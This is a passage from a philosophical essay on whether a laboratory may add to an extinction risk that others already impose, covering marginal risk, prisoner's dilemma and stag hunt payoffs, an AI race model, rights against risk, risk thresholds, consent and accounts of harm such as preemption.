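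Nefsky denies that this settles the matter, because there may be no precise point at which the victim starts to feel worse, just as no precise number of grains turns sand into a heap. As Nye presents Nefsky's challenge, we can't work out the chance of causing harm if there is no precise fact about which outcomes are harmful. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky has found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but has not shown that its conclusion is false.

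The question is easier when each act adds a definite probability of extinction. Nobody can perceive the difference between a 5.88% and a 7.76% risk, but whether everyone is dead is not a vague matter. Parfit finds it plausible that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not that a very small chance is no chance. Real estimates of these risks will be rough, but a chance can be above zero even if we don't know its exact size.

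Another objection to reasoning like Kagan's concerns how likely one act is to matter. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes Kagan's appeal to expected consequences, and *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes one of Budolfson's arguments. A supply chain may have so much slack that a shopper who knows about it can be fairly sure that one purchase won't change how many chickens a farm raises, so the chance that the purchase matters is well below the average. But no such slack would absorb the effect of an independent experiment that could kill everyone.

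### Two games

Laboratories that care mainly about themselves can do far more damage, and what each one stands to gain matters. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, can each run an experiment that carries an independent 2% risk of extinction. Each counts extinction as a loss of 100 to itself, so a 2% risk is an expected loss of 2, and each values its own results at 3. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

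| | B stops | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| A goes on | +1, −2 | −0.96, −0.96 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each laboratory does better by going on, whatever the other does, but if both go on, both end up worse off than if both had stopped. A gains 1 by going on if B stops and 1.04 if B goes on too, so a promise from B to stop would not make A want to stop. Parfit describes several solutions. A government can make the harmful choice impossible or penalise it, or people can become trustworthy enough, or care enough about others, to do their share. He notes that government action is hard to achieve between nations, for instance on nuclear weapons, because there is no world government.

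Now suppose the results are worth only 1 to each laboratory, less than the expected harm from the risk. But if one laboratory stops while its rival continues, it will lose scientists and funding to the rival, a loss of 3.

| | B stops | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| A goes on | −1, −5 | −2.96, −2.96 |

This is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If A is sure whether B will stop or go on, it prefers to do the same. With these numbers, stopping is better for A only if it thinks B is more than about 67% likely to stop.

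In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory would be worse off if it stopped, whatever the other did. This doesn't justify going on, because it gains about 1 by imposing a loss of about 2 on the other laboratory, and everyone outside the table also bears the risk. But the pressure might partly excuse the laboratory, which can't remove it alone. This excuse is weaker in the stag hunt, where the laboratory's only reason to go on is what it expects its rival to do. It may be able to check that expectation by asking, or change what the rival does by offering to stop if the rival does and to let the rival's inspectors in. If it has tried none of this, it is acting on a guess, and its rival may be making the same guess about it.

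Parfit holds in *Reasons and Persons* that someone who does the best he can, given what others do, may still not have done what he ought. If he could have persuaded the group to do something better, he ought to have done that. In his 1988 draft he adds that two people who want the same best outcome, and know that they do, can often reach it without communicating, because each will expect the other to aim for it. They may fail if a joker persuades each of them that the other will do something else. A laboratory that keeps announcing that its rivals will never stop could have a similar effect. However, a laboratory that has made a serious offer, and still thinks its rival is only 60% likely to stop, has a better excuse for going on than one that made no offer.

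### How a new entrant changes the race

Both tables fix the risk of each experiment at 2%, but a new competitor may raise that risk by making the others hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They say the model can also apply to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow the team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.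 The paper works out the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more teams, those cases are rarer, so each team has less to lose by cutting precautions. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

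The paper also considers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. In the first of these cases, weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford to be careful. In the second, the leader cuts its precautions as far as it must to stay ahead of the runner-up, so the danger is greatest when the two are close. With *e* at 1 and *µ* at 3, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

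| Teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 48% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

In the column where no team knows any capabilities, three teams choose complete safety. When a fourth joins, all four choose a safety level of 0.75, and the risk rises to 25%. Each team is equally likely to win, so the newcomer directly accounts for a quarter of that risk, or 6.25 percentage points. The other 18.75 points come from the three teams that posed no danger before it joined. A newcomer using the simple formula would leave those points out, because the formula treats the other teams' risk as fixed.

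Adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability, because a strong and therefore careful team is then more likely to win. With *e* still at 1 but *µ* at 10, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Halving enmity (*e*) in a race of four teams with *µ* at 3 also reduces the risk, from 40% to about 10% if teams know only their own capability, and from 48% to 28% if they know everyone's.

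Knowing about its rivals can therefore lead a team to act more safely or less safely. In the stag hunt, a laboratory that learns its rival intends to stop can safely stop too. In the race, Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Laboratories trying to reassure each other might do better to disclose what they plan to do than how much progress they have made.

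The model is simple, and its numbers are not forecasts for any real race. It also gives every team the same values, so it doesn't directly test the safer-actor claim. But it does show a problem with that claim. Precautions lower a team's score, so a team that refuses to cut them needs a large lead to win. Without that lead, it may make its rivals less careful and still not displace any of them.

### Rules, universal laws and like-minded reasoners

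Under several theories, whether an act is right depends on what would happen if others acted the same way. Under *rule consequentialism*, an act is right if it conforms to the best rules, which Kagan describes as those that would have the best overall results if everyone conformed to them. If a rule let every laboratory add a 2% risk, a hundred laboratories could do so, bringing the total risk to 87%. A rule against such experiments would avoid that danger, so the fourth laboratory should stop, even if its experiment relies on the same theory as the others' and adds no further risk.

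The main reply is that not everyone will conform. If three laboratories will go on regardless, the fourth cannot bring about a world where all of them follow the rule. Parfit argues in the 1988 draft that people would sometimes gain by ignoring what they believe others will do, but would more often lose, for example by leaving the accelerator slot to a careless laboratory. A rule consequentialist can write an exception for that case, but with enough exceptions the rule comes close to an ordinary calculation of marginal risk. The rule may still differ in a useful way, because someone choosing it has to consider who will apply it. An exception for laboratories that are safer than their replacements could do great harm if every laboratory believed it qualified.

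Kant's universal-law test asks whether a person could rationally will that everyone act on the same principle. In the prisoner's dilemma, nobody could rationally will that everyone continue, since each would be better off if everyone stopped. But the test is weaker when a single act makes no difference. Parfit points out in *Reasons and Persons* that someone can rationally will that nobody contribute to a cause if they know their own contribution would change nothing. Similarly, a laboratory could will that any actor continue if it knows that its stopping would leave the risk unchanged. This recalls Glover's point that the answer to "What if everyone did that?" depends on how fully one describes the act.

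The safer-actor claim does worse on Kant's test. Its principle might be that a laboratory should go ahead if it believes it is safer than its replacement. All hundred laboratories could believe that, whether or not it was true, so a laboratory that willed the principle for everyone would also will that all hundred go ahead.

The Kantian test has the same problem as the best rules, since rivals may continue regardless of what the fourth laboratory could will as a universal law. Parfit says that ignoring what other people will actually do can be disastrous. A Kantian can answer that the test was never meant to influence anyone. But then the test gives no reason to expect that stopping will make people safer, and the laboratory would need some other reason to accept that its experiment is wrong.

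On a third approach, the laboratory's choice may be evidence about what the others will do. Under *evidential decision theory*, a person should prefer the act that would be the best news, including news about how similar people will choose. Under *functional decision theory*, she should choose as if she were settling the result of the reasoning she shares with them. If A and B in the prisoner's dilemma reason in exactly the same way, either both will stop or both will go on, and A does better to stop. With the payoffs in the first table, stopping is still better on the evidential view if B is more than about 76% likely to choose as A does, whichever way A chooses. Critics object that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so whatever B is going to do, A would be better off going on.

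Even someone who accepts this approach has to ask which actors resemble her. For the fourth laboratory in the original, independent case, the answers would be:

- If the other three all reason exactly as it does, its choice settles the whole 7.76 points of total risk.
- If only one does and the other two will go on regardless, its choice settles 3.80 points.
- If none does, its choice settles 1.88 points.

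The most reckless laboratories are probably the least likely to consider these arguments. A laboratory that stops because of an argument about like-minded reasoners therefore has little reason to think that the reckless ones reason as it does, and its restraint won't persuade them either. Similar reasoning can also mislead, since several laboratories may each conclude that they are the safe one that ought to take part.

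## Does a duty not to endanger people forbid small risks?

A consequentialist can't judge the fourth laboratory's experiment without knowing what the other laboratories will do. Many people would object to the experiment on the simpler ground that nobody may gamble with other people's lives. On this view, the laboratory has a duty to each person it might kill, whatever its rivals are doing.

It is hard to say how much danger such a duty forbids, because almost every act has some chance of killing somebody. If the duty forbids all such acts, nobody may drive a car or use a toaster, which could start a fire that kills the neighbours. But if it forbids only acts that are certain to kill, a laboratory may run an experiment with a 20% chance of killing everyone. Robert Nozick discussed this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and a deontologist who can't solve it can give the fourth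 laboratory little guidance.

### A right against risk

Imposing a risk on someone can seem to wrong them even if no harm results. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never finds out. Smith calls this "pure" risk imposition, citing Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks". He thinks the man has violated his neighbour's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify the act, a bystander could use force to prevent it, and the state could fairly punish it. The natural explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed.

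The fourth laboratory's experiment is like pointing a revolver with fifty chambers and one bullet at everyone on Earth. Even if everyone survives, the laboratory will have done to eight billion people roughly what the man did to his neighbour.

Smith separates the risk that an act imposes from the risk that was there anyway. Someone who makes toast imposes on his neighbour only the risk of a fire caused by the toast, not the risk of dying in some other fire. By that standard, the fourth laboratory imposes its stand-alone risk of 2%, and the 5.88% from the other three is background risk.

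Taken literally, though, a right against all risk is infringed even by making toast. The philosopher David McCarthy accepts this, but holds that people may infringe a right if their reasons are strong enough, as when someone can save his own life only by taking another person's medicine. Smith objects that the reasons for making toast are trivial, so the right would have to count for even less. McCarthy's view also settles little about the fourth laboratory. The laboratory infringes eight billion people's rights, but it could still claim that its reasons are strong enough, and the view doesn't rule out counting its rivals' conduct among those reasons.

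McCarthy, following Thomson, argues that making toast differs from playing Russian roulette on a neighbour because only the roulette player intends to impose a risk. The laboratory might use this distinction to defend itself, since it wants knowledge and regrets the danger. Smith replies by imagining a man with a broken toaster. Someone offers him a slice of toast if he will play Russian roulette on his neighbour. If he plays, he does so only to get the toast and doesn't want to endanger anyone either, but he acts hardly any better than someone who enjoys the risk.

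### Drawing a line

Perhaps the right covers only risks above some *risk threshold*. Smith's example is one in 500,000. The fourth laboratory's experiment is 10,000 times riskier than that, so it would exceed any similar threshold. But setting a threshold creates other problems.

One problem is that some very small risks still seem wrong. Suppose the roulette player picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of killing his neighbour is now one in 600,000, which is below the line, but it is still wrong for him to pull the trigger. Smith proposes a second way of measuring risk, by how much special explanation the harm would need. The neighbour's death would need none, because the bullet has to be in some chamber. A fatal toaster fire would need more, such as a wiring fault or a cook who fell asleep. By this measure, roulette is highly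 risky however many revolvers there are, and making toast is not.

The laboratory's experiment then resembles roulette or toast depending on where its 2% risk comes from. If the risk is that the underlying theory is false, nothing else has to go wrong for everyone to die, and the case looks like roulette. If disaster would require several safety systems to break down at once, the case looks more like the toaster fire, although the probability is still 2%. It would be hard to believe that the experiment violates nobody's rights in this second case. Smith allows that people might have both a right against probable harms and a right against harms that would need little explanation. If they have both, the 2% experiment violates their rights wherever the risk comes from. The second right could also forbid an experiment with a one in a billion chance of disaster, if that chance were like the chance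 of a bullet being in the chamber.

Using the same probability threshold for every harm also ignores how many people could die. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, compares two cars that are equally unlikely to crash. A crash in the first would kill one person, while a crash in the second would launch the world's nuclear weapons and make the Earth uninhabitable. Someone who ignores every risk below a certain probability will see no reason to prefer the first car.

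Barrington also shows how to get around such a limit by dividing a risk into smaller ones. Boris and Doris are military commanders who want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's malfunctioned, it would hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If Doris's did, it would hit one of two buildings, with 99 or 101 people inside, so each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit. If both commanders ignore any possibility below 0.3%, Doris may fire and Boris may not, which is absurd. The fourth laboratory could likewise list four ways its experiment might kill everyone, each with a 0.5% chance, and claim to be under a 1% limit. The obvious remedy is to apply the limit to the total chance that an act kills, however it comes about.

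That remedy doesn't help if the laboratory divides its work into separate acts. It could run four experiments with a 0.5% risk each, which together carry almost the same 2% risk.

In a 2006 paper, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith use this kind of case against risk thresholds. Suppose a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. It is permissible to shoot him if he means to kill them, but not if he is innocent. If the limit is a 5% chance that he is innocent, and the actual chance is 4%, one may shoot. Now suppose two such skiers are about to start separate avalanches. Taken individually, one may shoot each skier, but the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 7.8%, so it seems that one may not shoot both.

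When several actors each stay within a limit on risk, the total can again far exceed it. If ten laboratories each run an experiment with a 0.9% chance of killing everyone, each complies with a 1% limit, but the total risk is about 8.6%.

Applying the limit to total risk would stop this, but it would favor whoever starts first. The first laboratory could go ahead, but the second would have to stop because it would bring the total to 1.8%. Where three laboratories had already created a risk of 5.88%, no one else could add even a one in a billion chance. Applying the limit to marginal risk is far worse, since even the last of the four reckless actors would stay within it. A public body could divide an acceptable total among the laboratories, allowing each of the ten about 0.1%, but a laboratory deciding alone doesn't know how many others there will be.

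### Endangering as a kind of act

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, accepts that each act in a series can be permissible when the whole series is not. His example is a man who takes his dog to work, although an unknown colleague is allergic to dogs. The dog could harm the colleague only if the two got stuck in a lift together, which is very unlikely on any one trip. If the man becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, each trip is as safe as before, but an accident becomes likely, and he can no longer call it a tragic coincidence. Tenenbaum's explanation is that following a policy is itself an action. A laboratory that plans four runs, each with a 0.5% risk, is therefore also carrying out a programme with a risk of about 2%, and can't avoid responsibility for the programme by considering one run at a time.

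This works for a single actor who controls the series. When ten laboratories act separately, nobody carries out the programme that has the 8.6% risk. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online post about whether to ignore tiny probabilities, recommends judging collective as well as repeated acts by their total effect. Its example is seatbelts. A 500-mile drive carries about a one in a million chance of death, but a lifetime of driving carries about a one in 100 chance. A commenter on the post replies that a driver who skips her seatbelt today may well reason the same way tomorrow, but has much less influence over other people. This reply seems right for the ten laboratories too, unless they have agreed on a common programme.

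Another option is to set no threshold and weight the duty by probability. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people would then count as much as killing 160 million for certain, and a 0.9% chance as much as killing 72 million. Every risk would count, so the ten laboratories couldn't each ignore theirs. But Tenenbaum thinks this method makes sense only for consequentialists. An investor multiplies returns by probabilities because she wants as much money as possible. A deontologist doesn't aim to minimize killing in the same way, so it is unclear what the product of a duty and a probability would measure. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it doesn't follow that running a 10% risk of telling a lie is a tenth as disrespectful. He makes the same objection to risk thresholds that vary with the seriousness of the duty.

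Tenenbaum thinks risk changes which act a person is performing. Killing someone, seriously endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act with different rules, though there are no sharp boundaries between them. Probability alone doesn't decide which kind an act belongs to. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that a passenger in his car may be in more danger than a man he fires at from ten metres away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering someone.

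A 2% chance of killing everyone surely counts as endangering them, even if others have endangered them already. The duty might still allow this, though, because one of Tenenbaum's sample rules lets a person endanger someone's life to secure "a very significant good". Stopping a murderer might justify a high-speed chase under this rule, but making another driver apologise would not. Ordinary research results probably wouldn't justify the laboratory's risk, but protecting people from a more dangerous experiment might. So the conduct of others can still matter, because protection from it can be part of the good that the laboratory claims to secure.

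On Tenenbaum's approach, a laboratory with a duty not to kill also has to find out whether its experiment could kill, even if it believes the experiment is safe. Similarly, a host who must not serve meat to vegetarians has to find out whether his guests are vegetarians, and "probably not" isn't enough. How much the laboratory must do seems to depend on the stakes. In another example, a man charges children $20 to stroke his llama, which he knows doesn't spit. Then he hears that one child is so allergic to llama saliva that it would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. He should now keep her away, and Tenenbaum suggests that with so much at stake he may no longer know that the llama won't spit. Likewise, a physicist who knows by ordinary scientific standards that an experiment is harmless may not know it well enough to risk everyone's life. But this gives little guidance on how much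 more evidence she needs.

### Ranking and filtering the options

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar thinks that deontologists can multiply the weight of a reason by the probability that it applies. He thinks they should reject the usual justification, that doing so produces the best results in the long run. But any decision under risk has to combine what is at stake with how likely it is, and he sees nothing consequentialist in discounting reasons this way. He answers the point about disrespect by counting disrespect among the reasons. He argues that the more likely an act was to breach a duty, the more disrespect it showed and the worse it was.

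The theory is deontological in how it weighs reasons and in what it then requires. An agent has a special reason not to kill people herself, beyond everyone's reason to want fewer deaths. She also has some freedom to choose less than the best. On one of the rules Lazar proposes, an act is permissible if no other act is better in expectation, or if every better act would either require an unreasonable sacrifice from the agent or be better only for her own sake. The fourth laboratory can hardly use that freedom, because although its staff may lose money and prestige if it stops, that is not an unreasonable sacrifice compared with the equivalent of 160 million killings.

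The laboratory could still argue that running the experiment is the better act. Suppose the results would enable the other three laboratories to remove their combined risk of 5.88%. If a death that the laboratory causes counts twice as heavily as one it fails to prevent, its own 2% risk counts as 4% and it may go ahead, but if such a death counts three times as heavily, the risk counts as 6% and it may not. Lazar doesn't say how much more heavily such a death should count, which the laboratory would need to know to decide.

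Barrington proposes a two-step method he calls *filtered maximization*. The agent first discards every act that carries too great an expected violation of her duties, whatever its benefits. She then chooses the remaining act with the best expected results. In his illustration, killing one person has a value of −10 million, and the filter removes any act whose expected violation is worse than −1,000. An agent may therefore take up to a one in 10,000 chance of killing one person if the benefits are worth it.

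Barrington counts eight billion killings as eight billion times as bad as one, so with his numbers the highest acceptable chance of killing everyone is one in 80 trillion. The fourth laboratory's risk is more than a trillion times that limit. Even the Brookhaven collider's risk, at the bound of 2 in 100 million that worried Kent, would be more than a million times the limit. The numbers are only illustrative, but any filter that permits driving to work and counts deaths this way will be extremely strict about extinction. Such a filter also works better than a fixed line when there are many actors, because if ten laboratories all went up to the limit, the total risk would still be only about one in eight trillion.

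Only the agent's own violations count at the first step, so what matters there is the laboratory's stand-alone risk. What the others do matters only afterwards, in choosing among the acts that pass. But this depends on how the duties rank. If the duty not to kill comes before the duty to save lives, no number of lives saved can make the experiment pass the first step. Barrington also allows duties of equal rank, which can compensate for each other. If the two duties are equal, the laboratory can offset its own risk by protecting people from the other three, so what the others do matters at the first step too.

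### A fair practice of taking risks

People accept some risks from each other because they gain from a practice in which everyone takes them. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) and earlier papers, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, and argues that exposing a person is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but they also get to drive, and people who don't drive still benefit from deliveries and ambulances.

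This differs from Nozick's suggestion that driving and mining are unlike Russian roulette because society values them and they are a normal part of life. Smith replies that making toast would be no worse if few people owned toasters, and that killing people by lot would be no better if a village had always done it. Hansson can answer the second case, because the custom does not benefit the people it endangers.

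The fourth laboratory's experiment is fair in one respect, since everyone faces the same 2% risk. But in a fair practice, people who bear a risk are usually also free to impose it on others. A farmer can drive on the same roads as the scientists, but she can't run an experiment that might kill them, and if everyone could, nobody would survive. A fair system can also compensate those it harms. Nozick considered making compensation a condition for allowing risky acts, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

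The practice also has to work to each person's advantage. With four laboratories, its benefits to each person must outweigh a 7.76% chance of being killed. A discovery that spared one person in four from an early death might be worth that risk. With a hundred laboratories the chance would be 87%, and it is hard to imagine any discovery worth that. Hansson's test can therefore limit the total risk, which a limit on the risk of each act can't do, but it doesn't determine which laboratory should stop.

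On this test, other people's recklessness makes it harder to justify joining the practice, even though it lowers the risk a newcomer adds. The more dangerous the others are, the less the whole practice benefits anyone.

### Could people consent to the risk?

Consent can make a risk permissible. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 2% chance of killing the patient if the patient agrees, and a climber who accepts the danger can't complain that her guide took her up the mountain. In these cases a person can avoid the risk by refusing, but nobody can opt out of an extinction risk. Someone who declines to take part in the laboratory's experiment is in as much danger as someone who volunteers.

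*Actual consent* would therefore have to come from everyone, not just the laboratory's staff and paid volunteers. Small children can't give it, and some adults would refuse. If every refusal counted, nobody could run any experiment with the slightest chance of killing everyone, however great its benefits. But if the laboratory ignored refusals, it would be imposing the risk on people who hadn't agreed to it.

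An appeal to *hypothetical consent* avoids this by asking what people would accept if they were informed and reasonable. Ronald Dworkin's objection to such arguments is that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement at all. At most, it is a reason to think that the risk is in people's interests. Those interests also differ. A woman with a fatal illness might gladly accept a 2% risk for a good chance of a cure, while a healthy ten-year-old has much more to lose.

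People also differ in their attitudes to risk. Lazar describes a proposal by the philosopher Lara Buchak that one should then defer to the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes. He isn't sure that she is right, but thinks one should be more cautious when the worst outcome is very bad. Either principle would make it hard to claim that eight billion people would agree to the fourth laboratory's experiment. The claim is easier to make for an experiment that reduces everyone's total risk, since even cautious people might welcome that.

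*Democratic consent* may be more practical, since voters and parliaments already decide about speed limits and nuclear power stations without asking every individual. But a national parliament represents only a small part of the people at risk, because even the most populous country has less than a fifth of the world's population. A worldwide vote would be better, though a majority doesn't usually have the right to gamble with a minority's lives just because it wants the results. People who lose an ordinary vote can also campaign to reverse the decision, which would be impossible after an extinction. A vote would still have some value, because it would take the decision away from the laboratory that stands to gain.

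### When enough is at stake

Many deontologists think that a duty gives way when enough is at stake, a view called *threshold deontology*. The surgeon may not kill one person to save five, but perhaps he may do so to save a million. This threshold is an amount of harm prevented or good achieved, whereas a risk threshold is a probability of harm. Smith notes that even Nozick, who comes close to treating rights as absolute, made an exception for averting what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Barrington suggests that preventing human extinction might justify a killing.

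A deontologist who lets expected lives saved count towards the threshold has to count expected killings too, so this does not help the fourth laboratory. Suppose its experiment has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction. It would save 800,000 lives in expectation, which might be enough to override an ordinary duty. But the fourth laboratory would have to override a duty not to take a 2% chance of killing everyone. The expected killings are 200 times greater than the expected lives saved.

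The surgeon who kills one person to save a million has a ratio of a million lives saved to one lost. The ratio cannot be that high when the harm risked and the harm prevented are both extinction. If the fourth laboratory could remove the whole 5.88% risk from the others, it would prevent about three times as many expected deaths as it risked causing. Even if everyone were certain to die without its experiment, the ratio would be only 50 to one.

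The laboratory's case is stronger than the surgeon's in one respect, because an experiment that lowered total risk would improve everyone's chance of survival, while the person the surgeon kills gains nothing. Suppose an asteroid has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a device that would certainly deflect it has a 2% chance of killing everyone itself. Using the device raises each person's chance of survival from 90% to 98%. A threshold deontologist could reasonably permit that, even though she would not permit killing one person to save three.

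Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary, since it is hard to see why saving 1,000 people should justify an act that saving 999 would not. A more practical worry, which also applies to the safer-actor claim, is that the laboratory would supply the estimates itself.

### If the other laboratories stopped

Some versions of the duty depend only on an experiment's stand-alone risk, so they apply in the same way if the other three laboratories shut down before the fourth decides. A right against risks above a fixed threshold still forbids an experiment with a 2% risk. So does Smith's right against harms that need little explanation, if disaster would be a normal result of the experiment. Barrington's filter also depends only on stand-alone risk, as long as the duty not to kill comes first.

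On the versions of the duty that allow reasons to be weighed against it, the shutdown matters if the laboratory was relying on its ability to protect people from the others. McCarthy, Lazar, threshold deontologists and anyone who holds Tenenbaum's rule about endangering people for a very significant good could have accepted that reason if it was strong enough, but the shutdown has removed it. On Hansson's test, the shutdown makes the experiment easier to defend, because the practice as a whole now carries a 2% risk instead of 7.76%.

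None of these versions gives much help to a laboratory whose only defence is that the danger already exists. The 5.88% risk from the other laboratories doesn't make the fourth laboratory's own 2% any less of an imposition, and on Hansson's test that existing risk counts against the fourth laboratory. A deontologist may be willing to compare the fourth laboratory with its rivals, but only if its experiment would protect people from them.

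## Does the duty lapse if someone else would do it anyway?

The fourth laboratory may have a better defence in pointing to a rival that would take its place than in pointing to the danger that already exists. Suppose again that the experiment needs the one free slot on an accelerator, and that a fifth laboratory will certainly take the slot if the fourth gives it up. Eight billion people will then face the danger of an experiment in that slot whatever the fourth laboratory decides. The fourth laboratory may have a duty not to endanger them, but it is hard to see whom it would protect by giving up the slot.

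### Williams's chemist

Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such warfare. The older man replies that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with greater zeal. He is making the offer partly because this other chemist alarms him. The case therefore combines the replacement claim and the safer-actor claim with the family's need for money.

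In a second case, a botanist called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers him, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one captive himself, in which case the other nineteen will go free. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives beg Jim to accept.

A utilitarian, a consequentialist who measures outcomes by people's happiness, thinks it obvious that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams objects that neither answer is obvious and that the one about George may well be wrong. A utilitarian holds people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls *negative responsibility*. This rules out the idea that each person is specially responsible for his own acts.

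George's opposition to these weapons may be what Williams calls a commitment, something a man has built his life around. A utilitarian counts it as one satisfaction among many, and expects George to give it up because another chemist's plans have changed the sum. Williams thinks it absurd to demand this of anyone. It would make George a channel between other people's projects and the best outcome, so that his acts no longer came from his own convictions. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal way". His objection isn't that George would feel bad. A utilitarian can count bad feelings, and in Jim's case they would count for almost nothing beside the captives' lives.

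Williams says that such considerations "do not in themselves give solutions" to practical dilemmas. He thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong for George and probably right for Jim, though Jim couldn't discover that just by asking a utilitarian's questions. He leaves open why the difference between killing people and letting someone else kill them has less force, or a different force, for Jim. He also asks how far an objection to killing is really an objection to the victims' deaths, whoever kills them, and how much it matters that the people at risk are actual and present, as Jim's captives are, rather than hypothetical, future or far away.

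Integrity gives the fourth laboratory little reason to hold back, because its scientists want to run the experiment and wouldn't betray their convictions by doing so. But Williams's other idea, that each agent is specially responsible for what it does, applies to them as much as to George. If he is right, the fourth laboratory can't treat its own experiment and the fifth's as two ways of reaching the same result.

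### If harming means leaving people worse off

George might reply that his taking the job will make nobody worse off. On the *counterfactual account* of harm, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. This account fits most cases well but gives strange results when someone else is ready to cause the same harm. Suppose a gunman kills a witness, and a second gunman would have killed her at the same moment if the first had not fired. This is *preemption*, in which one act causes a harm that another act would otherwise have caused. On the counterfactual account, the first gunman did not harm the witness, because she would have been no better off if he had not fired. The second gunman did not harm her either, because he never fired.

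Overdetermination leads to a similar result, since neither of Parfit's two gunmen, who fire simultaneously, leaves the victim worse off. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) adds a case with three gunmen in which no single shot makes a difference, because any two of the bullets are enough to kill. One bullet alone would not even injure the victim.

One repair is a *causal account*, on which harming is causing harm. The first gunman clearly caused the witness's death. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022), in *Causal Accounts of Harming*, describe this as a popular view that appears well equipped to handle the counterfactual account's main problems. But if harm means being worse off, a causal account still needs something to compare the victim's condition with. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version with a *historical baseline*, the person's condition before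 the event. The witness was alive before the gunman fired, so he harmed her. This baseline works less well when someone secretly halts a patient's recovery, because the patient ends up no worse off than she was before.

For the fourth laboratory, choosing between these accounts is much the same as choosing between the absolute and the marginal framing. On a causal account, its chance of harming everyone is the chance that its experiment kills them, which is 2% whether or not the fifth laboratory is waiting. The counterfactual account compares everyone's chances with what they would have been otherwise, and they are no worse if the fifth laboratory's experiment would be equally dangerous.

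*The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* proposes another repair, comparing the victim's condition with the condition she would have been in if the agent had done nothing. This would deal with the case of a man who beats someone up and says that he would otherwise have killed his victim, because he could also have done nothing. It is less clear that the repair helps when the threat comes from a second person, since the witness would still be dead if the first gunman had done nothing.

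Another option is to keep the counterfactual account and add that several acts can harm a person together, an idea that goes back to Parfit's sets of acts. In a simple version, a group of acts harms someone if she would have been better off had none of them happened, and no smaller group within it meets that condition. The second requirement excludes irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing nearby while two gunmen fire. The simple version doesn't count all three shots in the three-gunmen case as a harmful group, because any two of them already meet the condition. The philosopher Neil Feit therefore allows harmful groups to combine into larger ones.

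Carlson and colleagues argue that this leads to a contradiction. A man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers, though either would have cured him, and the second pill gives him heartburn. If he had skipped either pill, he would still have taken the other and been better off, so each pill harms him, and on Feit's account the two together harm him too. But if he had skipped both, he would still have the headache, so together they also benefit him. The same two acts can't be both harmful and beneficial overall.

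These accounts are also hard to apply to the accelerator slot, because they cover only acts that actually happen, and the second gunman never fires. The group approach may suit four laboratories that all run experiments based on the same mistaken theory, but if a fifth laboratory stays out because the fourth has taken the slot, there is no group to blame. Philosophers still disagree about such cases, and *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2026) argues that the earlier debate overlooked their true significance.

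A deontologist doesn't need to settle this argument, because an act can wrong people without harming them. Smith's roulette player wrongs his sleeping neighbour even though the chamber is empty, and the first gunman violates the witness's rights even if she had only a moment to live. So even if the fourth laboratory leaves nobody worse off, it may still wrong everyone. The laboratory could reply that it doesn't impose a risk on anyone either, since people would face at least as much danger without it. Whether that is true depends on the baseline against which the risk is measured.

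### Three baselines for one experiment

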